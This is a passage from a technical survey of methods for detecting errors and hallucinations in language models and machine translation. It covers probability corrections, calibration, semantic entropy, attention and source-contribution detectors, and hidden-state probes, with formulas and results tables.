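The last significant drop marks the end of the leading group. If the model wrote a token from this group, the token's score is the group's total probability. Any other token's score is its own probability. The output's score is the average of its token scores.

In an invented example, the three continuations of "Some animals" have probabilities of 0.34, 0.30 and 0.26, followed by 0.010, 0.009 and a long tail. Only the drop from 0.26 to 0.010 counts, because the first two drops are too small and the later ones are below 0.005. Each of the three tokens therefore scores 0.90 instead of about 0.3. The method needs no training, but Dinh and Niehues chose the settings 0.3 and 0.005 on development data with known quality.

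They tested the corrected score, which they call BoostedProb, in 19 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with output quality for each task.

| Task | Combinations | Raw probability | Output entropy | BoostedProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech translation | 4 | 0.143 | 0.366 | 0.386 |
| Text translation | 6 | 0.151 | 0.262 | 0.413 |
| Summaries | 3 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.141 |
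| Questions (maths and exams) | 6 | 0.016 | 0.089 | 0.104 |

Over all 19, the average correlation rose from 0.083 to 0.268, a gain of 0.185 (the paper's text gives 0.194). Output entropy achieves much of the same improvement, although it does not depend on which token the model chose.

Every method performs poorly on summaries and questions, which may be partly due to how quality was measured. The measure was BARTScore, the probability that another language model assigns to the output, and Dinh and Niehues doubt that it can rank the methods. When a language model judged quality instead, BoostedProb averaged 0.21 on summaries and 0.19 on questions, though more than half of the figure for questions comes from one small model's exam answers. The evidence for the correction is strong for translation but still weak for question answering.

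In eight further comparisons with the entropy of several sampled outputs, not grouped by meaning, BoostedProb did better in four, worse in three and equally well in one, with a fraction of the computation. It also did nearly as well as the extra output layer that Dinh and Niehues trained for their 2026 paper. Across the nine language pairs they tested with the Tower translation model, the average correlation was 0.16 for ordinary probabilities, 0.45 for BoostedProb and 0.48 for the trained layer, so BoostedProb achieved most of the gain without any training.

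BoostedProb's correction assumes that a model's most probable tokens are correct, which is often false for weak models. The smallest Whisper model translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", its leading candidates were "are", "have" and "go", all natural English but unrelated to the source. BoostedProb adds their probabilities, which gives the error a higher confidence score. For very weak models, BoostedProb did worse than the raw probability.

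Averaging token scores can hide a single bad token. In a side experiment, Dinh and Niehues replaced the mean with the lowest token score, which raised the average correlation for three translation models from 0.314 to 0.370. They still kept the mean to get a broader view of the whole output.

### Errors made with high certainty

The opposite failure, a wrong answer with a high probability, is harder to correct. The model could have learned something false in training. Simhi and co-workers at the Technion looked for a stranger case, in which the model can give the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one.

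In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again with a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a big school project. The model now got some of them wrong. The researchers measured its certainty in these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, that token's lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. They counted an error as certain if its certainty passed the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a balanced sample.

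*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 56 prompts. Between 9% and 43% of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The table shows some of these percentages for two sets of trivia-style questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ).

| Model | First-token probability, TriviaQA | First-token probability, NQ | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, NQ |
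|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 17.6 | 39.6 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 22.4 | 28.7 | 22.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 27.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 24.8 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 24.0 |

These are shares of errors on questions the model can answer, so they don't give the overall rate of confident errors. Any threshold on an imperfect score will leave some errors on the wrong side, but the certain errors also depend partly on the question. Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced them under different prompts. On Natural Questions, the sets of certain errors (by semantic entropy) overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion one.

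### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers train the base versions in the table to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then make the instruct versions by training the base models further to act as assistants. This post-training usually uses example conversations (instruction tuning) and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer.

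A confidence score is calibrated if one can read it as a percentage, so that 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

If a model gives all its answers a confidence of 0.9 and 70% of them are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the ECE of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities of all four options. It tests each instruction-tuned model with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking.

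| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | With chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning made every model more accurate, by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also worsened every model's calibration. Calibration worsened less in the larger model of each family. Using the chat template worsened it further, by a smaller amount. In another test, the models rated an answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers elicited the confidence.

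*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that most benchmarks reward confident guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version. For a chat model, the probability of an answer under one phrasing may therefore be weak evidence of how it would answer another.

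An error detector can still work when the model is poorly calibrated. If post-training raised every confidence but kept the order, ECE would get worse while AUROC and PRR stayed the same. The Mistral figures above are mixed on this point. The share of errors that counted as certain roughly doubled on TriviaQA when measured by semantic entropy, but fell on Natural Questions when measured by first-token probability. A fixed threshold, however, will surely fail. About 20% of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruct version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, so anyone who uses one version's cut-off on the other will miss many errors.

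The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token. For free text, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, used a strong language model to reduce each one to a short form, and took the share of the most common answer as the tested model's confidence. Base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruct models often were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

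Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model gives its top answer 70% probability on a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its prediction error by moving some probability away from those top answers, and training should produce such an easy improvement. But this requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is often possible for a one-sentence answer but often not when the answer follows a long chain of reasoning. They prove only part of this argument and conjecture the rest, but the experiments agree with its predictions. The result matters for any method that estimates uncertainty from repeated samples, because current assistants are post-trained and many of them reason before they answer.

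### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version in 2024. They aimed to detect answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed, which they call confabulations.

A second model puts two sampled answers in the same group only if each entails the other, that is, if each follows from the other. A strict application of this rule would separate "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" from "Canberra", although they don't disagree, because the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, which compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

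If group k contains a share pₖ of the samples, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Take ten answers to the question about Australia's capital:

| Meaning | Samples | Share | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The total is 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers name Canberra, the entropy is 0, because the only share is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If they name ten different cities, the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of 2.30 in all three cases.

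The entropy is a single score for the whole question, so a user who sees one of the two Sydney answers gets the same 0.80 as a user who sees Canberra. It would still be 0.80 if the seven answers had named Sydney and the two had named Canberra. Flagging a particular answer also requires knowing which group it falls into.

Papers compute "semantic entropy" in different ways. *HalluScan* (2026) counts samples, as in the table, and divides the entropy by its maximum, which gives 0.35 here. Counting needs only text, so it also works with closed models, as *ShED-HD* (2025) notes. *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each sample by its sequence probability. This uses more information, but Santilli and colleagues warn that it can bring back the length effects of the probability scores. *HACK* averages −log p over the groups without weighting them by size. For the shares above, this gives 1.42, because the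 single Melbourne answer counts as much as the seven Canberra ones.

Semantic entropy resembles the lexical similarity score from the translation work, which averages the similarity over all pairs of translations generated with dropout on. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and in the example 22 of them (21 for Canberra and one for Sydney) agree in meaning. If the similarity measure captured meaning perfectly, the average would be 22/45, or 0.49, compared with 1 if all ten answers agreed.

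Word overlap is an unreliable measure of whether answers mean the same thing. "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" share three of four words despite naming different cities, while "Canberra" and "It's the city of Canberra" give the same answer but share only one word. Overlap works better for translations, where the source fixes the content and a large change in wording often reflects a change in meaning. Similarity also comes in degrees, whereas entailment forces a yes or no. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, describe an intermediate score that treats the answers as points in a network linked by their similarity. The score equals the number of groups when they are cleanly separated and takes a value in between when they blur together.

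If a model assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.97, ordinary sampling will mostly return that answer because it leaves the network unchanged. Dropout changes the network, so it might make other answers more likely.

### Cost, performance and repeated errors

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and grouping them takes more. If each new answer is compared with one member of each existing group, grouping takes nine comparisons when all ten agree and 45 when they all differ, with each comparison run in both directions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the sampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer.

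Long answers are a bigger problem than the amount of computation. Two paragraphs about the same person rarely entail each other in full, so nearly every sample would form its own group and the entropy would be near its maximum for good and bad paragraphs alike. Vashurin and colleagues add that the models that judge similarity are often trained on short texts, which makes them less reliable on long ones. In practice, one has to split a long answer into single claims first.

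No score, including semantic entropy, has been reliably best in recent comparisons. Li and colleagues tested several scores on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models with two question-answering datasets, and the scores' performance varied a lot across models and datasets. They therefore combine the scores, flagging a question if some of them are unusually high compared with those of questions the model is known to answer correctly. A statistical correction keeps the rate of false alarms below a chosen limit. The combined method was more consistent, but it requires a set of questions with reference answers.

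Li and colleagues' test also favors sampling methods, because it makes disagreement among the samples almost part of the definition of an error. They counted a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 samples were right, so a model that answered correctly 17 times counted as hallucinating. They also judged the samples by ROUGE-L, which has the weaknesses described above.

No version of the method can detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. The entropy is 0 whether all ten samples answer Sydney or all ten answer Canberra. Taking more samples would not help much. If a model answers Sydney 95% of the time and Canberra otherwise, a set of ten samples will contain only the wrong answer about 60% of the time. With a very large number of samples, the entropy would approach 0.20, a quarter of the value in the example where seven out of ten answers were right.

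## Attention and outputs that lose contact with the source

Attention entropy was the weakest of the 2020 quality scores, but attention may be better suited to the narrower task of detecting hallucinations, translations that have nothing to do with the source sentence. When a system hallucinates, its attention to the source words should look unusual. Testing this requires many natural hallucinations, which are rare. Earlier studies of text similar to the training data had reported rates of 0.2% to 2%. Many researchers therefore provoked hallucinations, for instance by inserting random words into the source, without knowing whether their detectors would also find natural ones.

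### A sample of suspected hallucinations

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched for natural hallucinations. They trained a small German–English transformer on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million sentence pairs and kept the rest for analysis. After they removed badly matched pairs from the held-out third, about 1.3 million sentences remained to translate. These were too many to check by hand, so they scored the translations with ten detection methods. They generally took the 250 worst translations in each method's ranking and another 250 at random from the worst 5,000. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations.

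| Type of hallucination | Number | Meaning of the German sentence | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | Go up to the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply, marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Strongly detached | 90 | In Stockholm above all, bus and metro tickets cost too much | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." |
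| Oscillatory (repeating) | 86 | If the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |

These 294 hallucinations make up 9% of the sample. Another 1,073 translations had lesser errors, such as wrong names or missing content, and 2,048 were correct. The translators agreed closely on which translations were fully detached (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but much less on which were strongly detached (0.45).

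Among the methods that need no reference translation, average log-probability found the most hallucinations. It did about as well as COMET, which does use a reference. Two older attention rules did worse. Both were based on the belief that a hallucinating system puts most of its attention on the source's end-of-sentence token, which has little meaning. The first rule measured the share of attention on that token, and almost all the translations it flagged were correct. The second counted the source words that received a total attention weight below 0.2. It came second to log-probability but added little, because log-probability also found nearly all of the hallucinations this rule did.

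COMET-QE, a supervised quality estimator that uses only the source and the translation, also did poorly at detecting hallucinations. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, but few were hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that its training data had too few very bad translations. A later version, CometKiwi, was trained on data that included hallucinations and had an AUROC of 0.87 on the same sample, compared with 0.70 for COMET-QE.

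Most of the hallucinations also changed when the team ran the system with dropout. For each of 200 translations with low log-probability, they generated ten alternatives and kept the one that COMET-QE rated highest. This raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85%. The system could therefore translate most of these sentences correctly, so a detector is useful for choosing which ones to translate again.

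How the team chose the sample affects every result on it. It contains few hallucinations that all ten methods missed. It includes the correct translations that log-probability ranks as most suspicious, but not necessarily those that a newer detector would wrongly flag. This may favour newer detectors, although the sample also includes the hallucinations that log-probability finds most easily.

### Measuring unusual attention

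*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) replaced the older rules with distances between attention patterns. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least work, like moving a pile of earth into a new shape.

The method starts from the source attention mass, the share of attention that each source token receives over the whole translation. The team averages the attention weights over the heads of the last decoder layer to get Ωᵢⱼ, the weight that target token i puts on source token j. It then averages over the m tokens of the translation:

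πⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ Ωᵢⱼ

The simplest detector, Wass-to-Unif, measures how far this mass is from an equal division among the n source tokens:

d = ½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

Suppose a source sentence has four tokens with an attention mass of [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1]. An equal division would give each token 0.25. The differences are 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.90. The distance is half that sum, 0.45, which means that 45% of the attention would have to move to make the shares equal. The largest possible distance for four tokens is 0.75, when one token receives all the attention.

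The distance to uniform is computed after averaging attention over the translation, while attention entropy measures the spread for each target token separately. In a word-for-word translation of four tokens, each target token might put all its weight on a different source token. In a hallucination, all four might put it on the full stop. The attention entropy is 0 for both, but the distance to uniform is 0 for the word-for-word translation and 0.75 for the hallucination.

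However, good translations do not use every source token equally, so an equal division is a crude standard. The second detector, Wass-to-Data, compares a translation's attention mass with that of good translations from the same system. Its reference set is the 250,000 held-out translations with the highest COMET scores. For a new translation, the detector draws up to 1,000 from this set whose length is within 10% of the new one's, measures the distance to each, and averages the four smallest distances.

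This distance also depends on how far the attention has to move. Turning [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] into [0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1] means moving 0.6 of the attention by one position, so the distance is 0.6. Turning the original weights into [0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7] means moving the same amount by three positions, so the distance is 1.8. The distance used for Wass-to-Unif would be 0.6 in both cases.

Neither detector needs labelled hallucinations. COMET needs references to pick out the good translations, but using stored translations of any quality lowered AUROC only from 0.842 to 0.833. Comparing only translations of similar length mattered more, since AUROC was 0.807 without that restriction.

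The combined detector, Wass-Combo, uses the distance to uniform (rescaled) when that distance is higher than it is for 99.9% of the held-out translations. Otherwise, it uses the distance to good translations. The table gives AUROC on the 3,415 translations. The last column gives the false-positive rate, the share of non-hallucinated translations that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

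| Detector | All | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.711 | 0.802 | 59.0% |
| Share of ignored source words | 0.794 | 0.958 | 0.595 | 0.774 | 72.8% |
| Distance to uniform | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.698 | 0.722 | 72.2% |
| Distance to good translations | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.776 | 48.2% |
| Combination | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.857 | 0.789 | 47.6% |
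| CometKiwi (text only) | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.930 | 0.818 | 53.6% |
| LaBSE (text only) | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.846 | 0.897 | 26.9% |

Most of the combination's advantage over log-probability comes from oscillatory hallucinations. The combination is only slightly better on fully detached hallucinations and slightly worse on strongly detached ones. The best detector overall is LaBSE, a separate model that turns sentences in different languages into vectors. Its score is the similarity between the vectors of the source and the translation, so it doesn't use the translation system's internal values. The attention detectors need less compute because they don't require a second large model, but comparing the two texts with LaBSE finds more of the hallucinations.

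Guerreiro and colleagues also tested the detectors on the Romanian and Nepali translations from the 2020 quality estimation dataset. They counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of its three raters gave it the lowest score. This gave 237 hallucinations for Romanian, nearly all fully detached, and 30 for Nepali, nearly all oscillatory. The combination had an AUROC of 0.988 for Romanian and 0.902 for Nepali, compared with 0.920 and 0.264 for log-probability.

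So the Nepali system was usually more confident in its hallucinations than in its other translations. One possible reason is that once a system has repeated a phrase a few times, it becomes very likely to repeat it again. The sample has only thirty hallucinations, but the result is consistent with the German results, where log-probability was weak at detecting oscillatory hallucinations.

The combined detector misses some obvious failures. When the system copies the German sentence instead of translating it, its attention moves along the source word by word, as in a good translation. A simple text comparison would catch these copies. The detector also misses mild repetitions such as "design and design".

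### How many alarms would be false

The false-positive rates in the table look alarming if hallucinations are rare. Suppose a service translates 100,000 sentences and 100 of the translations are hallucinations. A threshold that catches 90 of them with a false-positive rate of 47.6% would also flag about 47,600 of the other 99,900 translations. Only about one flagged translation in 530 would be a hallucination, compared with one in 1,000 among translations picked at random.

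The real figure should be much better, because the test sample was unusually hard. Its correct translations were included mostly because some detector had marked them as suspicious. For fully detached hallucinations, the combination's false-positive rate was 3.6% on the German sample and 0.46% on the Romanian translations. No detector had selected the Romanian translations, and nearly all of their hallucinations were also fully detached. At a rate of 0.46%, the 100,000 translations would produce about 460 false alarms, and roughly one in six flagged translations would be a hallucination.

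Guerreiro and colleagues also tried a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary translations. It still caught most of the fully detached hallucinations, but it would flag about 1,000 of the 100,000 translations, and at least nine in ten of these flags would be false. A service could retranslate 1,000 sentences automatically, but might not want to pay people to check them.

### Other layers, and summaries

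The optimal-transport detectors use only the last of the decoder's six layers. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, examined all six on the same German–English data. They measured the distance to uniform at every step of the translation and averaged it. The mean distance was 0.296 for hallucinations and 0.249 for correct translations, so attention was more concentrated in the hallucinations. In one passage, however, they treat low concentration of attention as the warning sign.

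For fully detached hallucinations, the AUROC of this distance was 0.584 in the first layer, 0.946 in the third and 0.750 in the last. For oscillatory ones, it was 0.374 in the last layer, worse than guessing. The last layer had worked much better in the 2022 study, with an AUROC of 0.964 for fully detached hallucinations. The order of averaging probably explains much of the difference. In the last layer, the model concentrates its attention at each step even when it translates well, but on different source words as it proceeds. Averaging the attention over the whole translation first, as in the 2022 study, shows that it moved across the source.

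Other results from Onyshchuk and colleagues support this explanation. From one step to the next, attention moved less in hallucinations (an average distance of 0.082) than in correct translations (0.124). In fully detached hallucinations, the same source token nearly always received the most attention, and a score based on this had an AUROC of 0.957. The lack of movement was visible from the first steps, so a detector might stop a hallucination before the system finishes writing it.

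They then tried the distance to uniform on 1,116 summaries of news articles, using T5, a model with a separate encoder and decoder. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries and the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. The detector scored 57.2% on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 57.6% on XSum, a set of very short summaries of BBC articles. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the threshold on the same summaries it used for testing. MiniCheck, a supervised model that compares the summary with the article, scored 69.9% and 74.3% on the two sets.

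Attention weights record where a model took information from, but not how it used that information. A summary can draw on the right words in an article and still misstate how they relate. Suppose an article reports that a company cut 200 jobs after its profits fell, and the summary says that profits fell after the company cut 200 jobs. To write this, the model has to attend to the company, the jobs and the profits, just as it would for a faithful summary, but it reverses the order of events.

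Onyshchuk and colleagues give this explanation for the weak results, and it also fits their translation results. The AUROC of the distance to uniform, averaged over layers, was 0.937 for fully detached hallucinations but only 0.629 for strongly detached ones, which keep some connection to the source. However, they measured only how concentrated the attention was, not whether it was on the relevant words.

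### How much the source contributes

An attention weight is also an imperfect measure of how much a source token influences the output. An attention head multiplies each token's weight by a vector computed from that token, called its value vector, and adds up the results, so a token with a large weight but a short value vector has little effect. Source-contribution methods try to measure the actual influence of both the source tokens and the words the system has already written. They include the written words because a decoder can continue them fluently without using the source.

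Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used a method called ALTI+. It expresses each transformer layer's output as a sum of parts, one from each input token, and measures how much each part contributes to the sum. Combining these contributions across layers gives the percentage of a predicted token that comes from the source and the percentage that comes from the translation so far. The error score is based on the average source percentage over the translation, and a low average suggests a hallucination.

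Dale and colleagues tested ALTI+ on the 3,415 translations, counting 323 hallucinations, including 29 that the original paper treats as lesser errors. For fully detached hallucinations, its AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.935 for log-probability. At a threshold that caught 90% of them, 67% of the flagged translations were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. Over all hallucinations, the AUROCs were close, at 0.849 for ALTI+ and 0.830 for log-probability. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over a translation hides a detached passage when the rest draws on the source. In a direct comparison by Guerreiro and colleagues, ALTI+ was slightly better than the combined attention detector on fully detached hallucinations but clearly worse on the other two types.

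A low source contribution may not be a general sign of hallucination, though. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, provoked 2,200 hallucinations in an English–Chinese system by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a token at the start. They measured contributions with layerwise relevance propagation. This method starts from a predicted token and works backwards through the network, dividing a fixed total of relevance among the inputs of each layer according to their influence. At step t the contributions R of the source tokens xᵢ and the earlier target tokens yⱼ add up to 1:

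Σᵢ Rₜ(xᵢ) + Σ_{j<t} Rₜ(yⱼ) = 1

The total source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the original translations, by about 0.1. The contributions also came from fewer source tokens and changed less from one step to the next. This matches the fixed attention that Onyshchuk and colleagues later found in natural hallucinations. The disagreement with Dale and colleagues about the total may come from the different way of measuring contributions or from the artificial errors in the source sentences. The evidence that hallucinations draw on the same few source words throughout is more consistent.

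Xu and colleagues trained a very small neural network on nine such features, using about 1,000 automatically labelled examples. They tested it on natural translations of text unlike the translation system's training data, using EU legislation for German–English and TED talks for English–Chinese. The network's AUROC was 0.914 for German–English and 0.965 for English–Chinese. Tracing the actual contributions takes more computation than using attention weights, but the same features computed from attention weights gave only 0.701 and 0.686.

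The translation system's own probability did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.377 for German–English and 0.498 for English–Chinese. The team found that some faithful translations had low probabilities because they contained rare words, while some hallucinations made of common words had high probabilities. The good results for log-probability on the 3,415 translations may therefore depend on the text being similar to the training data.

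In a small trial on 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 9 of the 20 translations with the highest scores from the contribution-based detector were hallucinations. Xu and colleagues then required agreement with LASER, a text-only model similar to LaBSE. With each detector set to flag 1% of translations, both flagged only nine, and eight of those were hallucinations. Requiring agreement removed many of each detector's false alarms. It is unknown how many hallucinations the combination missed.

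### Attention in models without a separate source

General language models usually have no encoder for a source sentence. The document, the question and the answer so far all form one text, and each attention head divides its weight over all of it. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the attention on the given text, or context, with the attention on the model's own answer. If there are N context tokens and the model is about to write its t-th token, the averages for one head are

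A(context) = (1/N) × (total weight on the context tokens)

A(new) = (1/(t − 1)) × (total weight on the new tokens)

and the lookback ratio is

LR = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on a document of 100 tokens and 0.4 on the 20 tokens written so far. The average weight per token is 0.006 for the document and 0.020 for the new tokens, so the ratio is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.020), or 0.23. The ratio is low even though the document receives most of the attention, because each new token receives, on average, more than three times as much as each document token.

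The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 ratios for each token. The detector averages each ratio over a stretch of text, and a logistic regression turns the averages into a probability that the context supports the passage. Unlike the optimal-transport detectors, Lookback Lens is a probe and needs about 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the unsupported passages in summaries and in answers to questions about given documents. Its labels matched human labels in 97% of a sample of 70 summaries.

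When the boundaries of unsupported passages were given, Lookback Lens reached an AUROC of 0.912 for the answers and 0.888 for the summaries, while a probe on the hidden states of layer 28 reached 0.914 and 0.833. In practice nobody knows these boundaries, so the researchers also scored windows of eight tokens. Lookback Lens then reached 0.871 and 0.853, well below the hidden states' 0.973 and 0.952, but it outperformed them when the task changed. Using Lookback Lens to choose among eight candidate continuations as Llama 2 wrote raised the share of faithful XSum summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%.

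In the regression, a high ratio, meaning more attention to the context, predicted a supported passage for some heads, while a low ratio did so for others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads of the second kind keep the answer consistent with itself. A detector that used only one kind of head did worse than one that used the most strongly weighted heads of both kinds.

SinkProbe, a newer method, also works when there is no document to look back at. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, base it on attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention despite having little meaning. The marker at the start of a text is the usual example. In a text of T tokens, the sink score of token i is roughly the average attention it receives from later tokens:

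sᵢ = (1/(T − i)) × Σ_{u≥i} A_{u,i}

Here A_{u,i} is the attention weight from token u to token i. The method keeps the few highest sink scores of each head and trains a logistic regression on labelled answers to learn which scores indicate errors. The highest score almost always belongs to a prompt token, but lower-ranked scores more often belong to answer tokens. These lower-ranked sinks matter for detection, and they overlap with what Lookback Lens measures because strong sinks in the answer draw attention away from the context.

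In tests on four models and seven datasets, SinkProbe beat other attention-based detectors in most cases. The probe relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors, which influence the output more. As with translation, a large attention weight seems most informative when the token also contributes a lot to the output. Binkowski and colleagues caution that this association does not show that the sinks cause the errors.

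The distance to uniform can be measured in these models too. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Van Dijk (2026) computes it for each attention head as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the logarithm of the number of tokens minus the entropy of the attention weights. A probe on these values had an AUROC of about 0.84 on TriviaQA for three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. With one of these models, it reached 0.835, compared with 0.850 for a hidden-state probe from earlier work. Removing the 50 heads with the largest probe weights did not make the probe worse, so the information is spread over many heads.

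All three probes must learn which heads matter, and this differs from model to model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios for the same hallucinated token in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The ratios of heads in the same position were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A probe trained on one model is therefore of little use on another unless someone first works out which heads correspond. LEMON avoids this step by using a network whose output does not depend on the order of the heads within a layer. It still needs labelled outputs from some models, but not from the new model it monitors.

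## Probes trained on hidden states

Hidden states may show what a model did with the information it drew on, which attention weights leave out. Nobody knows in advance which of a hidden state's thousands of numbers, if any, distinguish wrong answers from right ones, so researchers train a probe on labelled examples to find a useful combination.

### From labelled answers to an error score

The first step in building a probe is to collect outputs from the model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) put questions from ten datasets to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. When a dataset was large enough, they used 10,000 of its questions for training and another 10,000 for testing.

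Each answer then needs a label. For most datasets, Orgad and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, labelled about 15,000 answers by Llama 2 without human annotators. They searched each answer for the reference, compared the two for similarity of meaning, and had a second language model judge whether a given passage supported the answer. They used the second model's judgments as the training labels. A probe learns to predict its labels, including any systematic mistakes in them. For example, labels based on word overlap often mark long answers as wrong, so a probe trained on them can score well just by detecting length.

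Next, the researcher saves the hidden states. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), the model processes the prompt and its own answer in a single pass, and the program stores every layer's hidden states at the last token of each. Saving more positions takes a lot of space. Salehmohamed and colleagues stored 96 positions in all 32 layers, which took about 25 megabytes per answer.

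The usual classifier is logistic regression. It computes the probability of an error from a hidden state h as

P(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, w · h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. In an invented example with a hidden state of three numbers, h is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w is (1.0, 0.4, 0.6) and b is −0.8. Then w · h + b = 0.5 − 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.5, so the probability of an error is 0.62. Real hidden states are much longer, but *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that the calculation takes less than half a millisecond.

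Training chooses the weights that minimise

−Σᵢ [zᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where zᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and pᵢ is the probe's probability of an error. The first sum is small when the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. The second, known as an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. Without a penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few thousand examples can easily fit accidents of the training set.

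Choosing a threshold and testing the probe require labelled answers that were not used in training. Developing the probe therefore requires reference answers, or a judge that stands in for them, but the finished probe can score a new answer without either.

### True and false statements

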